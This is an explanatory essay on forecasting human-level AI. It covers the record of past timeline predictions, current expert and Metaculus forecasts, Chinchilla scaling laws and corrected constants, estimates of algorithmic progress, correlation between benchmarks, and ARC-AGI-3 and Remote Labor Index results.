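The cleaned dataset contains six predictions from before 1980, which bear on the belief that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic. All six expected AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is (1/2)^6, or 1.6 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the forecasts were independent, and the early AI scientists were a small group who influenced one another.

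AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, however, describes a 1972 poll, reported by the AI researcher Donald Michie, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* lists their estimates of how long machines would take to reach adult human intelligence. Nobody chose 5 years, one person chose 10, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50, and 26 chose more than 50.

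The median answer in Michie's 1972 poll was 50 years, longer than most medians in surveys since 2005, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, though the poll seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that the poll's 63 answers far outnumber the 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the original dataset. The field as a whole may never have been as optimistic as Simon and Minsky, or it may have become less optimistic by 1972. Even so, 37 of the 63 respondents chose a period that had ended by 2022, so most of this more cautious group also predicted too early a date.

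### Forecasts current in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. For an expert who gives that an 80 per cent chance, the overall odds are even only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 per cent, since 62.5 per cent of 80 is 50. The year by which that expert thinks AGI more likely than not is therefore later than 2050.

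Forecasters on the site Metaculus give much earlier dates. In July 2026 they expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a handful of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The general AI milestone adds harder tests, such as a long Turing test and assembling a model car.

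AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so a consistent person should give similar dates for both, and the 69-year gap came from the wording alone.

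| Forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, with a robotics test | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | Strong professional standard in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
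| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Differing definitions account for part of the spread in predicted dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last one AI masters. If AI mastered 95 per cent of them by 2032 but did not master the last until 2048, the correct forecast would be 2048. An AI could pass the Metaculus tests without being able to do any particular job.

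The forecasters also differ. Anyone can join Metaculus, and people who follow AI closely have more reason to do so. The AI Impacts survey is the oldest of the three, and its respondents had not seen the reasoning models released from 2024 onwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had seen them, but the institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

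*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI companies automating their own research during 2027. Newspapers often mistook that year for the group's predicted date for AGI, but lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out, and some of his colleagues expected AGI later. The group forecasts the automation of coding separately from AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, so if the first date changes, the second may not change by the same amount.

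### What a failed date rules out

When a predicted year passes without human-level AI, that rules out arrival by that year but is little evidence about later ones. Suppose someone in 1960 was certain that it would come within a century and thought every year equally likely, at 1 per cent each. If it has not arrived by the end of 2026, 66 of those years have gone, and the full probability is spread equally over the remaining 34, at about 3 per cent each.

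Someone less certain in 1960, who gave only even odds of AI within the century, would have started with half a per cent a year. By the end of 2026 the remaining years would hold 17 of the original points, against 50 for "later or never". The chance of AI by 2060 falls from a half to about a quarter, but the chance for each remaining year still rises, from 0.5 to about 0.75 per cent. Past failures can make AI this century less likely overall without making 2035 a worse guess than it was in 1960. (Neither calculation uses anything people have learned about AI since then, which should matter much more.)

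The failed predictions count against the methods used to make them. Simon and Minsky relied on their sense of how fast their own field was moving, and were wrong by decades. Armstrong and Sotala gave a reason to expect such errors that does not depend on their faulty comparison. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and researchers predicting human-level AI get no such feedback. A confident date based on a researcher's impression of recent progress should therefore have wide error bars, even if the progress is real.

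Extrapolation has worked better for hardware than for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind", which takes a predictable amount of work and money, from progress by insight, which is much harder to date. Faster chips have mostly come from grind. A forecaster who uses chip speeds to predict when human-level AI will arrive has to show that the rest of the work is grind too, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step.

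Moravec's accurate forecasts were about chips, so they do not show that more computing power produces human-level ability. A better test is close, because Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, Moravec's 1988 forecast also put it in 2028, Kurzweil predicted 2029, and Vinge's range ends in 2030.

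## What more computation buys, and how much is due to better algorithms

Forecasting AI progress from the growth of computing power also requires knowing how much AI systems improve with more computation. For language models, researchers can predict part of this improvement quite precisely, because a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute rises. They know much less about how fast its success at tasks will rise. They also disagree about how much improvements in algorithms contribute, with estimates ranging from about twofold to sixtyfold a year.

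### A formula for error

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers measure its error, called the loss, by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then averaging over a large amount of text. A loss of 2 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^2, or about seven, equally likely tokens.

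A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss. The best-known one comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the results with:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Extra compute cannot reduce it.
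- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^a is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^b is the extra error that comes from limited training.
- A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results.

DeepMind's first set of constants was wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots on a published chart and refitted the formula to them. They noticed that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify margins of error as narrow as those it reported. A DeepMind researcher then confirmed that the team's fitting program had stopped too early.

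| Constant | DeepMind, 2022 | Corrected, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original constants imply that a developer should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, in line with DeepMind's own experiments.

### Ten times the compute

DeepMind tested its conclusions by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule C = 6ND, where C is training compute, that took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The corrected formula gives its loss as:

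L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

With ten times the compute, the developer can increase the product of N and D tenfold. Since a and b are nearly equal, the best plan is to increase N and D by about the same factor, roughly 3.2 (the square root of ten).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
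| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.025 | 0.021 | 1.863 |

Each tenfold increase in computation removes about a third of the remaining error that more computation can remove. The loss therefore falls by 0.053, then 0.035, then 0.023, while each step takes ten times as much computation as the one before.

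The lower rows are only a rough guide, because they lie far beyond the models used to fit the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this kind of extrapolation and found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The floor is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.03, a fifth of the error that Chinchilla had left to remove.

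The balance between model size and training data also matters. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised using most of any extra compute to make models bigger, so that a tenfold increase would make the model 5.5 times as big but its training text only 1.8 times as long. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they went wrong by extrapolating from the early stages of training. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had a similar imbalance, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla used a similar amount of compute and beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. By the corrected formula, a balanced model of the same design could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

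Developers now often choose a smaller model than this balance would suggest, because they also have to pay to run it. A model with 35 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss by training on 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30 per cent more compute, but it would then use half as much compute as Chinchilla to process each token. That saving would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use.

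### From error to ability

A small fall in error can produce a large rise in success when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the chance of a mistake at each step by a third.

| Compute | Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 3% |
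| 100 | 4.4% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 37% |

The error rate improves by less each time, but the success rate improves by more. The success rate must eventually level off too, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used an S-shaped curve to describe 179 models' scores on 38 benchmarks, and the curve predicted scores on most of the well-covered benchmarks fairly accurately. On the steep part of the curve, scores can jump suddenly even though the models are improving steadily.

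The scaling law predicts a model's loss, which is its average error over all tokens, rather than any of these scores. Most tokens have little to do with whether a calculation or a legal argument is right. Two models with the same loss can differ greatly at programming if one trained on more code. Nobody can therefore calculate the compute needed for human-level AI by putting a target loss into the formula.

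### Compute spent on the answer

A developer can also use more compute after training, each time the system works on a problem. Chess programs have always worked this way. A program that considers ten possible moves at every turn needs ten times the computation to look one turn further ahead, so it must examine 10^4 positions to look four turns ahead and 10^6 to look six.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A player with that advantage should take about 80 per cent of the points in a match. Deep Blue's builders had planned on a similar gain of 200 points. More computation has taken chess programs far beyond human strength, but each gain of the same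 size has required ten times as much computation as the last.

Language models gained a comparable method in 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length. This training takes compute because the model has to write many attempts. If the imaginary model with 10^11 parameters, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, attempts 100,000 problems 100 times each, at 10,000 tokens an attempt, it writes 10^11 tokens. Writing them takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP and learning from them takes about 6 × 10^22, which together add just over 1 per cent to the model's training compute.

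Training on ten million attempts takes seemingly little computation but produces only ten million grades, one for each attempt, whereas ordinary training corrects the model at every token. Longer tasks also require more computation per grade. If an attempt takes a million tokens, each grade requires a hundred times as much computation as it would for a ten-thousand-token attempt.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that early reasoning models gained roughly as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times more training compute. Training a hypothetical model with ten times the compute would take an extra 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP once, while having the original model write 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take an extra 2 × 10^15 FLOP for every answer. After accounting for the extra compute needed to run the larger model, reasoning uses less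 compute in total until the developer has served about 30 billion answers. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly, but a laboratory using the model on a few hard problems would never reach it.

### GPT-5's smaller training run

GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI used a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text and includes reinforcement learning. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the hundredfold growth of earlier generations. Some people concluded from this that scaling was dead.

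GPT-4.5 itself is evidence against that conclusion. It used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 in pretraining, the stage of learning to predict text. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 to estimate how much this increase should have improved performance, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected. The comparison is rough because it applies a trend from Meta's models to an OpenAI model. But it suggests that extra pretraining still helped and that OpenAI had found something else that helped more for the same money.

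GPT-5 is evidence that a better model doesn't always need a bigger training run. It is weaker evidence against the importance of compute in general, because training one model takes only part of the compute a company uses. Reasoning shifts some computation from training to answering, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

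### Dividing the credit before language models

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compared gains from algorithms and hardware in logic-puzzle solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring of large numbers, a type of planning problem and some forms of machine learning. It found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. In some cases, algorithms contributed more than hardware. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* quotes one in which calculations became 43 million times faster, with a factor of about 1,000 from processors and 43,000 from algorithms.

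Thompson and his co-authors gave computing power more of the credit. They measured how closely performance followed it in several fields:

| Field | Gain with ten times the computing power | Variation in performance that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit lower | 73–94% |
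| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |

Algorithms improved over the same years as hardware, so these percentages, which are calculated from computing power alone, also include the effects of better algorithms and anything else that improved over that time. The calculation for chess leaves only 12 per cent for everything else. Yet Thompson and colleagues also cite a study in which a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer, so better algorithms must have mattered a great deal.

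The evidence that computing power causes improvement is stronger, because it comes from engineers' tests. Weather forecasters, for example, can give a program twice the usual time and see whether its forecast improves. The protein-folding figure is the weakest in the table, because it relies on only five systems, and the later ones used new methods as well as more computing power.

### From twofold to sixtyfold a year

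For language models, researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how fast the training compute needed for a fixed result falls. If progress is threefold a year, a developer needs a third as much compute each year to get the same result. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b of 2025, for example, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. From this comparison, Epoch AI calculates a two- to fivefold improvement a year.

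The usual figure of threefold comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which measured the error on text of models from 2012 to 2023. Over the whole period, that rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions responsible by replacing the improved parts of a small modern transformer with older ones and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate measurements, including the change to the transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold.

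They found most of the missing progress by comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. To reach an easy standard, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023 gave a 352-fold advantage. The better balance between size and data that Chinchilla demonstrated added a factor of 3.7, and all the other changes together a factor of 2.6:

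352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

That gain is about 2.1-fold a year, and the transformer and the better balance account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. The result depends on a very long extrapolation, since the biggest LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP and the runs of 2023 used about 10^22. The 2024 study also looked for algorithms whose advantage grows with scale and found the effect negligible. However, it relied on statistics from published models, which differed in many ways at once, while Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments.

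Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores instead of error on text and estimated software progress at about sixfold a year. To estimate how much of a model's score came from compute alone, they compared Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, then credited software with the remaining improvement. The result depends heavily on which Llama family they used, and each family had only four models. The estimate is fourfold a year with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1, in which extra compute seemed to help less.

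*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in December 2025, gives the highest estimate. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match a score falls after a developer first reaches it. The author tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach each level of a benchmark index. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which shows how few models each one relied on. The author's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 200.

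There are good reasons not to treat the 60-fold estimate as the rate at which the best systems improve. Matching an existing model's performance is easier than reaching it first. A small model can learn from a large model's answers, a method called distillation, and the estimate does not count the compute that went into the large model. Developers may also have trained newer models for the benchmarks, and many of these models reason at length, which shifts some of the compute from training to use.

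*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold among the models it studied, while algorithms available to everyone contributed a factor of 7.5. Technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier. Developers' private techniques also mattered, with differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed for the same capability.

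| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Error on text, compared with an LSTM | 2.1-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Error on text | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark score | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Capability, with post-training included | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) |
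| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Benchmark score that others have already reached | 16-fold or 60-fold |

Other measures give different rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites research on the price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on hard science questions. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, that price fell by a factor of 3.2 a year.

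The choice of baseline can change the measured rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer trains a larger transformer every year without changing the design, which needs half the compute of an ordinary transformer. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer is always twofold, so progress measured against that baseline is zero. But the same models become about 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

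The term "algorithmic progress" may also be misleading, because Epoch AI thinks better training data explains a large part of the efficiency gain. It points out that a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their designs are not very different. Developers now filter their text heavily, have models write some of it, and pay for material aimed at particular skills. Rodney Brooks thought accounts of scaling left out this kind of human effort, though it does not involve a new idea about intelligence.

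### When an algorithm needs a large computer

When an algorithm helps more at larger scales, there is no single way to divide the credit for progress between algorithms and computing power. Suppose a new method is equivalent to 8 times as much compute in small runs and 350 times as much in large ones, and computers become 100,000 times more powerful. The total gain is 35 million-fold, but the algorithm's share is 8-fold if we count it first and 350-fold if we count the increase in computing power first.

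| Counted first | Credit to the algorithm | Credit to computing power |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 8-fold (12% on a logarithmic scale) | 4.4 million-fold (88%) |
| Computing power | 350-fold (34%) | 100,000-fold (66%) |

Both calculations are valid. One way to avoid choosing between them is to average the results over all possible orders, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* did for image recognition. It gave compute and algorithms about 45 per cent of the credit each and data 10 per cent. This divides the credit fairly, but it does not show what would have happened if one of the three had stopped improving.

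Finding good algorithms also takes compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* notes that some methods can help little in small runs, or even do harm, so a researcher with a small computer may reject them. Teaching GPT-2 to reason by reinforcement learning, for example, would probably have been a waste of time, because so few of its attempts would have succeeded. Conversely, Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, said that many ideas "look good at small scale" and then fail at large scale.

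*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case of algorithms' dependence on compute, in which a better algorithm improves AI only if there is enough training compute to use it. Real algorithms are less dependent on added compute, since the transformer beat the LSTM even in small experiments, and Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same compute.

These results fit the weak claim about hardware better than the strong one. Faster computers helped researchers recognise good methods and made those methods more valuable, as Moravec expected. But if the estimate for the LSTM is right, a developer who had kept the old design would have needed hundreds of times more compute by 2023 to match the new one, so the new idea was still needed even as hardware improved. McCarthy's position in 1976 allowed for both better hardware and new ideas to matter.

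Slower growth in compute would probably also slow algorithmic progress, though nobody knows by how much. Better data may depend less on scale than new network designs do. In 2026 Epoch AI observed that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation.

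## Whether gains on separate tasks add up to general ability

If better data explains much of AI's recent progress, developers may be adding skills one at a time. Training a model on ten thousand solved legal problems should make it better at law, but it is less obvious that the model will also get better at chemistry, or at a job nobody has thought of training it for. Unless training on some tasks also improves performance on others, rising scores on many tests are weak evidence that human-level AI is near.

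### From one game to many tasks

Deep Blue's builders programmed chess knowledge into the machine. AlphaGo learned from human games and from playing itself, but its networks could take in only a Go board and put out only Go moves. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with just the rules, without human games, and reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. However, only the learning procedure was general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one trained on chess could not play Go.

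DeepMind's 2022 network Gato used one set of parameters for 604 tasks. Its developers turned words, pieces of images, button presses and robot-arm movements into tokens, then trained the network to predict the next token in recordings, mostly of specialised systems doing those tasks. Gato could caption pictures, play old video games and stack blocks, though often not as well as the systems it imitated.

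Gato's developers still had to choose its tasks. Early language models trained mostly on ordinary web text, with no list of tasks, yet they beat many specialised programs at translation, summarising and similar jobs. Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president, told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains much wider abilities. People differ in this respect, because brain damage can destroy someone's language but leave their ability to do mathematics or play chess intact.

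Since 2024, developers have added reinforcement learning on problems they select or build, so they are again choosing tasks, and far more of them than before. A modern model's breadth could therefore come from the text it was trained on, the many chosen tasks, or both.

### Scores that rise together

Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has. AI models' scores on different benchmarks do correlate. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs, using a measure that is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

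Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged five to fifteen, spelling and sprinting would correlate strongly because older children are better at both. Epoch AI warns of this in its own data, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

To find out how much of the variation a single factor could explain, researchers use factor analysis or a close relative called principal component analysis. The method looks for the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. It then looks for another sum, unrelated to the one already found, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. Here are four invented models and two tests:

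| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Average | Mathematics minus programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 30 | −20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 30 | +20 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 70 | −20 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 70 | +20 |

The average accounts for 80 per cent of the variance, the usual measure of how much scores differ, and the gap between the subjects accounts for the other 20 per cent. These models differ mainly in how good they are overall and a little in which subject they do better in. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, the average and the gap would each account for half.

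Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, applied the method to real models, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. One component explained about half the variance in scores. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest mathematics problems to 0.30 for graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI filled in many missing scores with estimates based on similar cases, which may make the models look somewhat more consistent than they are.

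Another component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and completing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because different benchmarks rank models so similarly, Epoch AI puts every model on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a method developed by Ho and colleagues. The scores behind this index are the ones in which it found the Claude component. It works like an examination board's method for comparing students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

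expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent.
- α is the slope, which determines how sharply scores rise around that point.

ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of puzzles, and WeirdML, a machine-learning test, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes, which measure how sharply scores rise with ability, are 0.21 and 0.08. A model whose ability rises from 140 to 150 on the same scale should go from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML. The same improvement can therefore raise scores quickly on one test and slowly on another.

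The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them. According to Zvi, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 173.4, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was next at 169.8.

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI rebuilt the index as a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope together. Each AI model's published score is the average of its range, with a 90 per cent interval around it. The new version also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. It uses only benchmark scores and makes no assumption about release dates or training compute, so any steady rise over time comes from the data.

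The formula assumes that each model has a single capability, so the intervals do not cover the possibility that one scale is the wrong description. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the related criticism that the distances on the scale come from modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ. Under this formula, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent on a test counts as much as a rise from 73 to 88.

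People would fit badly on a single scale of ability with language models, because one number can't rank a model both above and below the same person. Most people can solve the original ARC puzzles but would do little better than guess on graduate-level physics, whereas many language models have been strong at the physics and weak at the puzzles.

### One ability or many purchases

High correlations do not show why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar data. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers pay for that work because customers want all the abilities. Similarly, pupils at a rich school may do well in both French and chemistry because the school hires good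 teachers for both, even though learning French doesn't help with chemistry.

Claude's record is slight evidence that getting better at some tasks does not automatically make a model much better at others. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and office work, and its models became excellent at those without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries, which would be wasteful if general training improved models at those industries' tasks anyway. But training on that material could still make models considerably better at other tasks.

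Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks that they can't have trained on, and checking whether the scores follow the general component. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so the available tests are not a fair sample of tasks.

AI could reach human-level performance in either world. In the contingent world, Epoch AI expects broad improvement to continue for as long as developers can fund it, but "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". AI would remain unable to do a task if nobody had paid for improvement on it.

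### Puzzles and games made to be new

Chollet designed ARC to reward efficient learning on unfamiliar tasks, so it comes closer than most benchmarks to the test Epoch AI wants. In the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent in December 2024, and 88 per cent when it used far more computation per puzzle.

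ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, launched the next two versions a year apart. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules interact, and reasoning models at first scored only a few per cent. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

| Version | Launched | What the solver must do | Time until a frontier model scored above half |
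|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from a few examples | About five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24 March 2025 | Infer several interacting rules | About nine months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 March 2026 | Discover a game's rules and goal by playing | Just over five months |

GPT-6 Astra scored above 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, because ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

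In July, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this low score reflected the test set-up. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it left out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

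News reports then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still an enormous gain. Memory also made a big difference. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard one.

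The Standard harness is better for ranking models, but the Provider Adapter seems closer to how a person plays, since people remember why they made their last move without writing it down. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should solve the games under the Standard conditions. Fable 5.2 later scored 79 per cent under those conditions and 97.7 per cent with its provider's harness, so the gap has been shrinking.

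ARC-AGI-3 also measures how much experience a player needs, counted in actions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could finish the games, but found that frontier models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules.

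Astra did this partly by inventing a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and what sequence of moves to make. In a separate trial that allowed it to run code, it wrote small programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. This resembles the combination of networks and symbolic programs that Marcus recommended, except that the network wrote the programs.

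Astra learned these games efficiently by Chollet's own measure, but the result doesn't show that it would learn anything else as efficiently. Some of the games are public, so a developer could build thousands of similar ones to train on, and outsiders couldn't easily tell. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Its games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of real life lacks.

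### Paid work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 freelance projects, which its researchers collected from 358 professionals on Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The index leaves out physical work, jobs that require talking to the client, and jobs whose results take a long time to judge.

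Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index came out in late 2025, the best system passed 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later results of 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's launch figures for Fable 5.2 included another gain, which Zvi considered large and important.

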